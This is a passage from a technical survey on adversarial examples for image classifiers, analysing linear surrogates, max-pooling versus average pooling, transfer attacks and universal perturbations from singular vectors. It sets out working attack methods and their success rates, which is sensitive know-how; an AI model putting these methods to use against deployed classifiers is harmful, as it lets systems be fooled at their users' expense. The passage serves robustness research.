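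Skip connections reduce this error. In a simplified residual network without batch normalisation, Balduzzi and colleagues find that the correlation between gradients falls as ¾ to the power L. The best single matrix therefore has a cosine of about 0.12 with each Jacobian after fifteen blocks. U is no longer that matrix, because of the missing factor of one half. The path calculation gives U a cosine of ⅔ to the power L/2, or about 0.05 after fifteen blocks, which is still about nine times the value for a plain network. With batch normalisation, the correlation between gradients falls much more slowly, roughly as 1/√L, and is still about 0.1 after 100 layers.

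These formulas may not hold for trained networks, because training makes the weights depend on one another and on the images, and the gates depend on both the weights and the images. If the products along the paths from a pixel to a class tend to have the same sign, the open paths are a fair sample of all paths, and U and J(x) can agree well at any depth. They can also disagree completely, as in the absolute value example. Balduzzi and colleagues expect gradients at different inputs to become more alike during training, but they analyse only networks at initialisation. On VGG-16, the surrogate's perturbations fool the original network several times as often as random noise does. That is hard to reconcile with a cosine of 0.006, so the trained network must be much closer to its surrogate than a random network would be.

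### Random networks that one step can fool

For random networks with few layers, by contrast, theory predicts that linear attacks succeed. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves that gradient descent finds small adversarial perturbations for most inputs if each layer is much narrower than the one before. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that one gradient step is enough for networks with one wide hidden layer. Both theorems bound the Euclidean length of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel.

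The proof for a ReLU network uses an input scaled to length √d, where d is the number of input values. With high probability, the output's magnitude and the gradient's length are then both about 1, regardless of d. The gradient also hardly changes within a distance that is small compared with √d. A step of roughly constant length along the gradient therefore changes the sign of the output, and that step is only about 1/√d as long as the input. For d = 150,528, the input has length 388, and the bound derived by Bubeck and colleagues gives a probability of at most 2.5% that a step of length 2 in a fixed direction flips any given gate.

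They add that the proof would also work with the sum of the hidden units' weight vectors, each multiplied by its output weight, as the direction. This sum does not depend on the input, and it equals the surrogate's row up to a constant factor. Its cosine with the gradient is 0.71, so the attacker needs a step about 1.4 times as long as a gradient step. The linear surrogate therefore provably gives a universal perturbation for random networks with one hidden layer, which the attacker adds or subtracts depending on the predicted class.

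Bubeck and colleagues also tested networks with up to six hidden layers. With one hidden layer, the gradient step changed the sign for all 10,000 samples once the input dimension and the width exceeded 50. Deeper networks also reached 100% sign changes, but needed larger dimensions and widths.

Bartlett and colleagues extended the theorem to any fixed number of layers, with widths that may grow or shrink from layer to layer. They attribute the adversarial examples to these networks being very close to linear around a given input. However, the proof requires the narrowest layer to have at least (Cℓ log d_max)²⁴⁰ˡ units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max is the largest width and C is a constant. Even if ℓ and C are 1 and the logarithm is 10, that is 10²⁴⁰ units. The experiments of Bubeck and colleagues are therefore better evidence for networks of realistic size.

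For deep networks, this kind of linearity supports J(x) more than U. By the cosine formula, a surrogate step through fifteen layers would have to be 181 times as long as the gradient step. If the gradient step has length 1, the surrogate step is almost half the length of the image, and the gates would not stay fixed over such a distance. Bartlett and colleagues show that a random network whose depth grows as a power of the input dimension can compute a nearly constant function, which has no adversarial examples. They leave open whether trained networks keep the near-linearity of random ones.

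### The toy network at a closed gate

The cosine applies to a small step, but a larger perturbation can move the input into a region where other gates are open. In the toy network at x = (1, 2), class A scores 3, class B scores 0, and the gate of h₂ is closed because its input is −1.

The true gradient of A's score is (1, 1), so a gradient step subtracts ε from both inputs. The input to h₁ falls to 3 − 2ε, while the input to h₂ stays at −1. A's score falls steadily to 0 at ε = 1.5 and stays there because h₁ has switched off too, so the attacker can get at best a tie. Many small steps do no better than one, because the gradient stays at (1, 1) until h₁ switches off and is zero after that.

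The surrogate's step adds ε to x₁ and subtracts it from x₂. The input to h₁ stays at 3, and the input to h₂ rises to 2ε − 1. The gate of h₂ stays closed up to ε = 0.5, so the score does not change. Beyond that the gate opens and the score becomes 5 − 4ε, so the class flips once ε exceeds 1.25.

| Budget ε | A's score after the gradient step | A's score after the surrogate's step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
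| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −1 |

The gradient step does more damage than the surrogate's step when the budget is below 1, and less when it is above 1. Because the surrogate ignores the closed gate, the first part of its step is wasted, but the step also moves towards activating a unit that can then lower A's score. The gradient contains no information about that unit. The surrogate's direction is the best one in this example, since no perturbation with a budget below 1.25 flips the class.

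The outcome depends on which gates a step opens. If the input to h₂ were −10 instead of −1, the surrogate's step would have no effect until ε reached 5. In a deep network, a single step can open some gates and close others, and the surrogate's matrix doesn't show which.

### Measuring local linearity

How misleading the gradient can be within a budget is something one can measure. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define the local linearity error as the largest gap, over all perturbations δ within the budget, between the actual loss and the loss that the gradient at x predicts:

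γ(ε, x) = max |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x)|.

If we use A's score instead of the loss, γ for the toy network at (1, 2) is 0 up to ε = 0.5. It then grows as 4ε − 2 until ε = 1.5, where h₁ can switch off too.

A small γ guarantees robustness only if the gradient is also small. Qin and colleagues prove that a perturbation within the budget changes the loss by at most |δ·∇L(x)| + γ(ε, x). The first term is the change that the gradient predicts, which Goodfellow and colleagues argue can be very large in high dimensions.

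Qin and colleagues measured γ on CIFAR-10 during adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an attack has perturbed. The perturbation budget was 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. γ was around 10 when the attack took only one or two gradient steps per image, and around 0.1 when it took four or more. The networks trained against weak attacks had learned a highly curved loss surface on which gradients are a poor guide for the attacker, as at (1, 2) in the toy network. These networks appear robust when tested with weak attacks but not when tested with stronger ones.

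They then added γ and the predicted change to the training loss as penalties. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network's accuracy fell from 54.2% under a weak attack to 51.1% under the strongest. A network with the same architecture and activation function, trained with ordinary adversarial training, fell from 56.8% to 48.8%. On ImageNet, training with the new method was also five times as fast because it needed fewer steps to find each perturbation.

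Local linearity concerns J(x) around one image. It doesn't imply that J(x) is similar at other images, which U would need. Gupta and colleagues came closer to testing this similarity on their network for handwritten digits. For each boundary between two classes, they collected points by interpolating between images and their adversarial versions, then fitted a hyperplane to those points. The fit had a predicted R² of at least 0.9 for 38 of 81 boundaries, where 1 would be perfect. They conclude that the boundaries are largely linear, but more than half fell below 0.9, and the network had only three layers of ReLUs.

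When they repeated the test on an adversarially trained network, none of the 81 boundaries reached 0.9, and most values were close to 0. This is compatible with Qin and colleagues' finding that strong adversarial training makes the loss more linear, because the loss can be nearly linear around each image while its slope points in different directions at different images. In that case J(x) would be reliable at every image, but no single matrix could replace it.

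### Attacks that use the exact pieces

Croce and Hein go beyond following the gradient and solve the attack exactly within one region at a time. The network is affine inside each region, so finding the smallest perturbation there that reaches another class is a convex problem standard solvers can handle. Sometimes the region containing the original image already contains the best perturbation. Otherwise, the attack samples random points near the best perturbations found so far and solves the problem in each new region it finds, up to 1,531 regions with the settings they used.

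In the toy network, the region around (1, 2) contains only the tie at ε = 1.5. The neighbouring region, where both gates are open, contains the better solution at ε = 1.25. An attack that samples points from both regions would find it.

On two small networks for handwritten digits, they compared their results with the true optimum, which they got from an exact but slow solver. The region search found the optimum for all 50 test images. DeepFool's perturbations were 12% and 14% longer on average, and up to 61% longer in the worst case. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) applies the method to convolutional and residual networks with more than 2.5 million units, checking only 400 or 500 regions. Only the ReLUs and max-pooling add faces to a region, because the other layers are already affine.

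The two-stage linearisation of Bibi and colleagues keeps one layer of ReLUs. They linearise everything before that layer and everything after it around a chosen input, which gives the approximation

B·max(Ax + c₁, 0) + c₂.

For this small network they derive formulas for the mean and variance of each logit when the input contains normally distributed noise, and they use these to design noise that fools the original network. On LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, the simulated means were mostly within 10% of the formula, although for the digit 4 the ratio of the two was 0.58. The variances fit less well, and the simulated values were typically about half of those from the formula. One nonlinearity is evidently enough to predict the mean of most logits, but the nonlinearities in the other layers clearly affect the variance.

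### A separate linear map for every input

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) shows that the output of modern language models can be written as a matrix times the input, even though these models do not use plain ReLUs. Many of their nonlinear components multiply a signal by a factor that depends on the signal. The Swish activation, for example, computes x times sigmoid(x), where the sigmoid is a smooth curve from 0 to 1. Golden runs the model on a given text, holds each of these factors at its value for that text, and differentiates what remains. He treats the normalisation layers and the attention weights in the same way. For models with up to 70 billion parameters, multiplying the resulting matrices by the input reproduces the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million.

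The linear surrogate U is a single matrix for all inputs and may be exact for none, whereas Golden's matrices are almost exact for one input. Unlike J(x) in a ReLU network, they have to be recomputed for even a slightly different input. With Swish at x = 1, the fixed factor and the output are both 0.731. At x = 1.1 the true output is 0.825. Multiplying 1.1 by the fixed factor gives 0.804, while extrapolating from x = 1 with the ordinary derivative, 0.928, gives 0.824. A map that reproduces an output exactly can therefore be worse than the derivative at predicting the effect of a perturbation.

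## The error from replacing max-pooling with average pooling

In networks such as VGG-16, the surrogate also replaces max-pooling with average pooling. Gupta and colleagues always deleted the ReLUs at the same time, so their experiments don't show how much error the replacement adds. However, the two pooling operations are simple enough to compare directly.

### One entry or four equal shares

Take a window with the entries 0, 0, 0 and 8. Its maximum is 8 and its average is 2. The two operations respond differently to small changes:

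| Change to the window | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 |
| Add 1 to the three zeros | 8 | 2.75 |
| Add 1 to the 8 | 9 | 2.25 |
| Add 1 to all four entries | 9 | 3 |

The derivative of the maximum is 1 for the largest of the four entries in the window and 0 for the others, while the derivative of the average is ¼ for every entry. Both sets of derivatives add up to 1, so the two outputs change by the same amount when all four entries change equally. Otherwise, as long as the largest entry stays the largest, the error is the change in that entry minus the mean change in the window. The cosine similarity between the two gradients is ½, whichever entry is largest.

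Max-pooling over a window of four entries gives the path through the largest entry a weight of 1 and the other three paths a weight of 0, while average pooling gives all four a weight of 1/4. If each entry is the largest equally often, 1/4 is the correct weight on average. Deleting a ReLU is cruder in this respect, because it gives every path a weight of 1 even if the ReLU is active only half the time.

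The weight may be correct on average, but it is wrong for any particular image. In the random model of the previous section, the cosine between a row of U and the corresponding row of J(x) is the square root of the share of open paths. Each max-pooling layer keeps a quarter of the paths, so it halves the cosine. The reduction is slightly smaller when a ReLU layer comes directly before the pooling, because the largest entry has an open gate unless all four gates are closed. With half the gates open at random, 15/64 of the paths survive a ReLU layer and the pooling after it, compared with 1/8 if pooling picked an entry at random. VGG-16 has five such pairs and ten other ReLU layers, which gives a cosine of about 0.0008, down from 0.006 without the pooling. Since the surrogate of the trained VGG-16 does far better than noise, that network must be even further from the random model than the ReLUs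 alone suggested.

### Why the average is the natural choice

The usual argument for replacing the maximum with the average uses Stein's lemma. If the inputs to a function are jointly normal, the weight of each input in the best affine fit equals the function's average derivative with respect to that input. For a ReLU, this derivative averages to the probability that the unit is on, as in the previous section. For the maximum, the average derivative with respect to each entry is the probability that the entry is the largest. If shuffling the four entries does not change their joint distribution, this probability is a quarter for each, so the best affine fit is the average plus a constant.

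For four independent standard normal entries, the linear fit to the maximum is the average plus 1.03, the mean of the maximum. The maximum has variance 0.49 and the average has variance 0.25, so the fit explains about half the variance of the maximum.

Real entries in a window are unlikely to be independent, because neighbouring positions read overlapping patches of the image. If every pair has a correlation of 0.9, the average explains 97% of the variance in the maximum. But this figure measures variation across images, where neighbours mostly rise and fall together. A perturbation can change neighbours by different amounts, and the cosine between the derivatives of the maximum and the average is still only ½.

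Another argument connects the average to the deletion of ReLUs. Matoba, Dimitriadis and Fleuret (2023), in *Benefits of Max Pooling in Neural Networks*, write the maximum of two numbers as

max(a, b) = (ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) + a + b)/2.

Removing the ReLUs from max-pooling turns it into average pooling. The maximum of two numbers is max(a, b) = (a + b + ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a))/2. Without the ReLUs, a − b and b − a cancel, which leaves (a + b)/2. Applying this simplified formula to two pairs and then to the two results gives the average of four numbers.

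This depends on the choice of formula, though. Šíma and Cabessa's *The Power of Max Pooling Layer* uses a shorter one, ReLU(a − b) + b. Deleting its ReLU leaves a, so the surrogate would use only one fixed corner of every window. Both formulas are exact until we delete the ReLUs. The average is preferable because it treats all four entries alike, as the maximum does.

### How far the average is from the maximum

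Matoba and colleagues also find the affine function with the smallest worst-case error, without assuming a normal distribution. For d entries between 0 and 1, it is the average plus (d − 1)/(2d), and its largest error is also (d − 1)/(2d). With four entries, the added constant and the largest error are both 0.375. The maximum equals the average when all entries are equal, and exceeds it by 0.75 when one entry is 1 and the others are 0. Adding half of 0.75 to the average makes the errors in these two cases equal in size. If the entries range from 0 to 8 instead, the added constant is 3, so the fit for the window (0, 0, 0, 8) is 2 + 3 = 5, which is 3 too low.

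In the worst case, then, the average is not much better than ignoring the window and always using 0.5, which is never off by more than 0.5. *The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling* (Matoba, Dimitriadis and Fleuret, 2022), an earlier version of the work, calls the average "only slightly informative about the maximum".

Much better approximations exist, but they are nonlinear. Matoba and colleagues build them from the maxima of smaller groups of entries. For a window of four, their formulas give these errors:

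| Terms in the approximation | Largest error |
|---|---|
| A constant | 0.5 |
| A constant and the average | 0.375 |
| These, plus the mean of the maxima of all groups of three | 0.1 |
| These, plus the mean of the maxima of all pairs | 0.0625 |

They also trained ordinary ReLU networks of the same depth as these approximations to imitate the maximum of random numbers. Making every layer four times as wide did not noticeably reduce the error. Šíma and Cabessa prove that no ReLU network of depth 2 can compute the maximum of more than two non-negative numbers exactly. At depth 3, four ReLUs are enough for the maximum of four numbers. A 2 by 2 max-pooling layer therefore adds more nonlinearity than one layer of ReLUs, and replacing five max-pooling layers in VGG-16 is a substantial change.

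### Sparse features after a ReLU

In a convolutional network, max-pooling usually follows a ReLU, so its inputs are never negative and many are exactly zero. If a channel detects a rare feature, most of its windows contain only zeros and a few contain one large number. A normal distribution describes such entries poorly, so Stein's lemma no longer applies.

In the extreme case, each window has at most one nonzero entry. The maximum then equals the sum of the entries, which is four times the average, so the best weight for each entry is 1 instead of 1/4.

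For a less extreme case, suppose each of the four entries in a pooling window is independently 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. The best affine fit to the maximum then gives each entry a weight of (1 − q)³, which is 0.73 for a feature present at 10% of positions and 0.125 for one present at half of them. Average pooling uses 0.25 for both, so it gives the rare feature too little weight and the common one too much. Because the best-fit weights differ by a factor of almost six, using the same weight for both can reverse the sign of an entry of U that combines the two channels.

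However, deleting the ReLUs causes an error in the opposite direction. It gives both features a slope of 1 instead of about 0.1 and 0.5, which favours the rare one by a factor of five. The maximum of the ReLUs equals the ReLU of the maximum, so we can apply Stein's lemma to the signals before the ReLU, which may be closer to normal. The best weight for each signal is then the probability that it is both the largest and positive. For independent signals, this is 0.086 if each is positive 10% of the time and 0.234 if each is positive half the time. The surrogate uses 0.25 for both, so the net effect is still to favour the rare feature, but by a factor of 2.7 instead of five.

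The partial cancellation doesn't help in every window. Suppose the signals before the ReLUs are −6, −4, −2 and 8. In the original network, the ReLUs turn them into 0, 0, 0 and 8, and max-pooling passes on 8, a strong sign that the feature is present. The surrogate averages the four signals without applying the ReLUs and passes on −1.

The average approximates the maximum worst in windows with one large entry and several zeros. Matoba and colleagues argue that windows with a large gap between the maximum and the other entries are uncommon in natural images, because many recent image classifiers work well with little or no max-pooling. But those classifiers learned their features without max-pooling, while the surrogate keeps weights that the original network learned with it, and these weights may depend on isolated strong signals.

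### Changes that cancel within a window

*Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies the opposite of adversarial perturbations, changes that leave a network's output exactly the same. For a linear layer, these changes form the null space of its matrix, the set of inputs the matrix maps to zero. For average pooling, the null space contains every change that sums to zero within each window.

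A pooling window of four entries can change in four independent directions, and three of them have no effect on the average. The first pooling layer of VGG-16 reduces 3,211,264 numbers to 802,816, so changes in 2,408,448 independent directions have no effect on the output of its average-pooling replacement, whatever the image and however large the change.

Some of these changes greatly affect the original network. Adding (1, 1, 1, −3) to the window (0, 0, 0, 8) gives (1, 1, 1, 5), which leaves the average at 2 but lowers the maximum from 8 to 5.

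Max-pooling is also unaffected by some changes, but not the same ones as average pooling. Chen and colleagues show that a change leaves the maximum the same if at least one entry ends up equal to the old maximum and none ends up above it. In the window (0, 0, 0, 8), the three zeros can all rise to 8 without changing the maximum, even though the average rises from 2 to 8. The changes that don't affect max-pooling depend on the values in the window, and therefore on the image, so no fixed matrix can reproduce this behaviour.

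The surrogate's derivative is the same for all four signals in a pooling window, so U cannot emphasise one over the others. Any pattern in the perturbation finer than a window must come from the filters before the pooling layer.

Equal shares can still be a good choice for an attacker. Suppose the window is (5, 6, 7, 8) and the attacker wants to lower the maximum and can change each entry by up to 2. Lowering only the largest entry gives (5, 6, 7, 6), with a maximum of 7, while lowering all four gives a maximum of 6. If the attacker could change each entry separately, moving all four together would never be worse than following the true derivative. But the attacker can only change pixels, and a pixel change that moves one entry in the desired direction may move its neighbours the other way. Equal shares then waste part of the budget on entries that don't affect the maximum, especially when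 one entry is much larger than the others, as in (0, 0, 0, 8).

A 2022 experiment by Matoba and colleagues may reflect this weakness of the true derivative. They used FGSM to attack a CIFAR-10 network with four max-pooling layers and three versions that used convolutions and ReLUs instead. The max-pooling network was more accurate under attack than two of these versions and matched the third, which had more than twice as many parameters. Matoba and colleagues suggest that max-pooling is more robust because a window's output can change only through its largest entry. But FGSM takes a single step using the true gradient, so the result could also mean that the gradient is a poor guide once another entry becomes the largest. A stronger attack could distinguish the two explanations.

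### Changing only the derivative

An attacker can also choose a derivative between these extremes, with more weight on the largest entry but some on the others. Wang, Tong and He (2023), in *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, tested several such choices on ResNet-50, which has a single max-pooling layer near the input. They ran the network normally and altered only the derivative in the backward pass. They tried the perturbations on nine other networks, three of which were adversarially trained. The test used 5,000 ImageNet images that all the victim networks classified correctly, a perturbation budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, and ten steps for the iterative attacks.

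In one experiment, they replaced a random share of the zeros in the max-pooling derivative with ones. The average success rate over the nine victims was highest when they replaced about 30% of the zeros, and declined after that. Wang and colleagues write that even with every zero replaced, the attack did better than with the true derivative. Their detailed results don't fully support this. These appear to be for MI-FGSM, a version of I-FGSM that adds momentum by combining each gradient with those from earlier steps. Averaging them by type of victim gives:

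| Zeros replaced | Success on six ordinary victims | Success on three adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.5% | 13.0% |
| 30% | 37.3% | 17.7% |
| 100% | 29.8% | 18.2% |

When every zero in the derivative was replaced with 1, the success rate was lower than with the true derivative on all six ordinary victims and higher on all the adversarially trained ones. This case is the most relevant to the linear surrogate because the resulting gradient is a constant multiple of the one from average pooling, apart from small differences at the image borders. The constant doesn't affect an attack that uses only the gradient's signs. So for ordinary victims, the average-pooling derivative on its own seems to make transfer worse.

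Wang and colleagues then replaced the random choice with a softmax. An entry with value zᵢ receives the share

exp(t·zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t·zⱼ),

where the sum runs over the window and t is a setting they call the temperature. At t = 0 every entry gets the same share, as in average pooling. As t grows, the shares approach the true derivative. For the entries 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, a temperature of 10 gives shares of 3%, 9%, 24% and 64%. For (0, 0, 0, 8), it gives practically everything to the 8. A high temperature therefore spreads the gradient only when several entries are close to the maximum, which is also when a small perturbation could change which one is largest.

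Wang and colleagues tested temperatures from 0 to 15 with MI-FGSM. A temperature of 0 gave the lowest success rate, and performance levelled off from about 10. Even at 0, the attack beat unmodified MI-FGSM, but that advantage may come entirely from another part of their full method, which also replaces the ReLU derivative with a smooth curve. This could explain why the result seems to contradict the fall on ordinary victims in the table. The best temperature also depends on the scale of the signals, since multiplying every signal by ten has the same effect as multiplying the temperature by ten. For VGG-19 they used a temperature of 1.

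To separate the two changes, they ran the attack on ResNet-50 with each one alone, using a temperature of 10. They used MI-FGSM and PGD, a close relative of I-FGSM that usually starts from a random point within the budget. The success rates on one of the victims, Inception-v3, were:

| Altered derivative | PGD | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16.3% | 26.2% |
| Max-pooling only | 20.3% | 34.2% |
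| ReLU only | 29.4% | 41.5% |
| Both | 35.4% | 47.6% |

Changing only the max-pooling derivative raised the success rate by an average of 4.1 percentage points for PGD and 7.6 for MI-FGSM across all nine victim models. This is a large gain for a change to one layer, although the ReLU change, which affects many layers, helped more. With PGD, combining the two changes raised the success rate by slightly more than the sum of their separate gains. These results don't support average pooling, because at a temperature of 10 the largest entry usually keeps most of the gradient.

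These experiments measure transfer, which is different from fidelity to the original network. In a benchmark of 1,000 images with a perturbation budget of 16, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that I-FGSM perturbations computed on ResNet-50 succeeded on 99.6% of images on ResNet-50 itself but on only 17.7% on Inception-v3. Single-step FGSM was much weaker on ResNet-50, at 49.2%, but almost twice as successful on Inception-v3, at 32.8%. Similarly, a modified derivative can transfer better while describing ResNet-50 less accurately. Measuring its fidelity would require comparing the perturbations' success on ResNet-50 itself, but the results of Wang, Tong and He are for the nine other networks.

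## Universal perturbations from singular vectors and Fourier patterns

The class-wise perturbations of Gupta and colleagues come from comparing rows of U, so each one targets a particular class. An attacker can also use a linear map to get one perturbation for all images, by looking for the input direction in which a small change to the image changes the output most.

### The direction a matrix stretches most

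The first singular vector of a matrix A is the vector v of length 1 for which Av is longest, and the length of Av is the first singular value. These lengths are Euclidean, which doesn't suit a budget that limits each input value separately. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, therefore use the (p,q)-singular vector, which maximises

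‖Av‖_q subject to ‖v‖_p = 1.

The q-norm of a vector is the q-th root of the sum of its absolute entries, each raised to the power q. As q grows, the largest absolute entry dominates the sum, and the ∞-norm equals that entry. With p = ∞, all entries of v lie between −1 and 1, so εv stays within the budget.

In the toy network, U has the rows (−1, 3) and (0, 0). Its ordinary singular vector is parallel to the first row, about (−0.32, 0.95). With p = ∞, the singular vector is (−1, 1), which changes A's score by 4. Its sign is arbitrary because a matrix stretches v and −v equally. Here, (−1, 1) is the class-wise perturbation against B, and (1, −1) is the one against A.

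With more classes, the two methods can give different results. If moving along some direction raises all 1,000 logits by 10, the matrix stretches that direction greatly, but no prediction changes. The class-wise formula uses only differences between rows, so such a direction has no effect on it.

### The generalised power method

Khrulkov and Oseledets find the singular vector with an iterative method that Boyd published in 1974. For p = ∞, each iteration replaces v with

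sign(Aᵀψ(Av)), where ψ(z) = sign(z)·|z|^(q−1) for each entry z.

The vector inside the outer sign points along the gradient of ‖Av‖_q. Each iteration is therefore like an FGSM step, except that the result replaces the previous perturbation instead of adding to it. Because norms are convex, an iteration never reduces ‖Av‖_q.

The method may miss the best direction, depending on where it starts. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (−3, 1), and q = 2, so that ψ changes nothing. If the method starts from v = (1, 0), then Av = (1, −3) and AᵀAv = (10, −1), whose signs are (1, −1). The next iteration returns the same signs, so the method stops with a stretch of √17, or about 4.12. If it starts from (1, 1), it stops immediately, with a stretch of only √13, or about 3.61.

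For 64 images and the first pooling layer of VGG-19, the matrix would take up roughly 30 terabytes. As with U, the method doesn't need to write it out, because it only needs products with A and Aᵀ, which backpropagation can compute. A backward pass that starts from a vector w gives Aᵀw. Since Aᵀw is linear in w, the gradient of vᵀAᵀw with respect to w is Av.

### Jacobians of hidden layers, stacked over images

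Khrulkov and Oseledets apply the method to the Jacobian of a hidden layer, on the assumption that a large disturbance there will spread to the output. They compute this Jacobian at each image in a batch and stack the matrices on top of each other. The singular vector of the stack maximises the total response over the batch,

Σⱼ ‖J(xⱼ)v‖_q^q,

where J(xⱼ) now refers to the hidden layer. The attack needs some images but no labels. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) counts it among the first universal attacks of this kind.

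The experiments covered VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with a perturbation budget of 10 out of 255. The main experiments used q = 10 and the same 64 images for every perturbation. The best fooling rates were 52% for VGG-16, 60% for VGG-19 and 44% for ResNet-50. With q = 5, the rate for VGG-19 rose to about 63%. Using 16 images was enough to reach 56%.

The data-driven algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needs about 3,000 images to reach a 60% fooling rate. When Khrulkov and Oseledets ran it with 128 images, it took about ten minutes and fooled VGG-19 on roughly 20% of images. They estimate that their method takes about a minute with 32 images and 30 iterations. With 10,000 images, the older algorithm outperforms theirs.

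Khrulkov and Oseledets also suggest the singular value as a measure of a network's vulnerability. Their results for individual layers don't support this:

| Layer | VGG-16: singular value | VGG-16: fooling rate | VGG-19: singular value | VGG-19: fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second pooling layer | 1,166 | 52% | 785 | 60% |
| Block 3, first convolution | 2,200 | 39% | 1,275 | 33% |
| Block 3, second convolution | 3,147 | 50% | 1,601 | 50% |
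| Block 3, third convolution | 6,283 | 50% | 3,064 | 52% |

In both networks, the layer with the smallest singular value gives the best perturbation. One likely reason is that singular values depend on how each layer is scaled. In a ReLU network, multiplying a layer's weights and biases by ten makes its singular value ten times as large, but if the next layer's weights are divided by ten, every prediction stays the same.

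Khrulkov and Oseledets acknowledge that singular values do not correlate with fooling rates within a network, but they report a rough correlation between networks. They say singular values are generally largest in VGG-19 and smallest in ResNet-50, the same order as the best fooling rates. However, they compare only three networks, and VGG-16 has a larger singular value than VGG-19 in all four layers in the table.

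The perturbations transfer well between networks. The one from VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet-50 on 47%, more than those networks' own perturbations did. Many of the perturbations look like dense collections of edges, and Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest they disrupt the edge detection most image classifiers learn in their early layers.

### What the stack keeps and U discards

Each Jacobian in the stack reflects which gates are open at a real image, so a unit contributes only for the images where it is on. Suppose again that h₁ in the toy network is on for 90% of images and h₂ for 10%. With q = 2, the direction (1, 1) changes h₁ by 2 and h₂ by 0, so the mean squared response is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The direction (1, −1) affects only h₂ and gives 0.4. Without the ReLUs both directions give 4, so their effect on the surrogate's hidden layer is no basis for choosing between them.

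Stacking also differs from averaging the Jacobians. In the absolute value network from earlier, if half the images lie on each side of 0, the slopes average to 0, the same as U. The stack adds up squared responses, so slopes of opposite sign don't cancel, but the singular vector doesn't indicate which way the output moves for a given image.

For q = 2, the total response equals vᵀMv, where M is the sum of the matrices J(xⱼ)ᵀJ(xⱼ). *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) uses a similar matrix to attack neural networks that decode noisy transmissions. It smooths the loss with random noise, then derives a universal direction in closed form from the second-moment matrix of the loss gradients.

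### Sparse singular vectors

In *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024) limit how many pixels the perturbation changes. After each multiplication by Aᵀ, their method keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero, gradually keeping fewer until about 5% of pixels remain. They used 256 images to compute each perturbation and allowed it to change a pixel by up to its full range.

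They compared this attack with the original dense singular vectors and with a direct search, which maximises the actual change in a hidden layer without linearising it. Both dense attacks had a budget of 10 out of 255. Some of the fooling rates were:

| Network | Direct search, dense | Singular vector, dense | Singular vector, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5% | 50.1% | 94.6% |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.7% | 34.3% | 89.1% |
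| Inception-v3 | 23.6% | 27.9% | 85.0% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 29.5% | 26.0% | 52.5% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 11.1% | 13.5% | 15.2% |

The dense singular vectors beat the direct search on eight of the nine networks tested, so linearising the layer did not obviously weaken the attack. However, Kuvshinova and colleagues tuned the layer separately for the singular vectors, while the direct search used the layers that suited the sparse attack.

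The sparse and dense results are not directly comparable because the sparse perturbations can be much larger. Changing 5% of pixels by their full range gives a perturbation up to 5.7 times as long, in Euclidean norm, as changing every pixel by 10 out of 255. On four networks, Kuvshinova and colleagues found that the sparse attack needs to change 0.27% to 0.56% of pixels to match the dense one. Even then, the sparse perturbation can be 1.3 to 1.9 times as long. Changes this large will flip many gates, so the Jacobian at the clean image may not predict their effect well.

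Early layers gave the strongest attacks, as in 2017. The best value of q in the sparse attack was 1 for all nine networks, whereas Khrulkov and Oseledets had found about 5 on VGG-19. In 2023, Tsymboi and colleagues adapted the dense method to language models.

### Why convolutions have wave-shaped singular vectors

These attacks need images because the gates depend on them. The linear surrogate has no gates, and if it consists of convolutions, the form of its singular vectors is largely predictable without the weights. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) prove in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* that these singular vectors are waves.

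Consider a row of N pixels and a filter k that computes

y(n) = Σₘ k(m)·x(n + m).

Let the input be a wave, x(n) = exp(iωn), which completes a whole number of cycles over the row. Shifting this wave by m pixels multiplies it by exp(iωm), so the output is

y(n) = [Σₘ k(m)·exp(iωm)]·exp(iωn).

The bracket is the same at every position, so the filter returns the same wave multiplied by a number that depends only on the frequency. This means the convolution is diagonal in the Fourier basis. It requires wrap-around borders, where a filter that runs off one edge continues at the opposite edge, because otherwise the shifted wave would be cut off.

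For example, a simple edge filter subtracts from each pixel the value of the pixel to its right. It turns a flat row into zeros but doubles a row that alternates between 1 and −1. Applying the filter twice multiplies the alternating row by four. The same holds for images, where the waves are stripes at various angles.

Real layers have several channels. At each frequency, such a layer multiplies the vector of channel strengths by a small matrix, and stacking layers multiplies these matrices together without mixing frequencies. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the problem therefore splits into 50,176 separate problems, each with three unknowns, the strengths of one wave in red, green and blue. This means every singular vector can take the form of one wave with some mix of colours. Tsuzuku and Sato show that skip connections and batch normalisation at test time preserve this structure.

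### Pooling, borders and the last layers

Average pooling is a convolution that keeps only some of its outputs. Keeping every second pixel makes some waves indistinguishable. For example, the flat row 1, 1, 1, 1 and the alternating row 1, −1, 1, −1 both become 1, 1. With a stride of 2 in both directions, frequencies merge in groups of four, and each singular vector is a combination of waves from one group.

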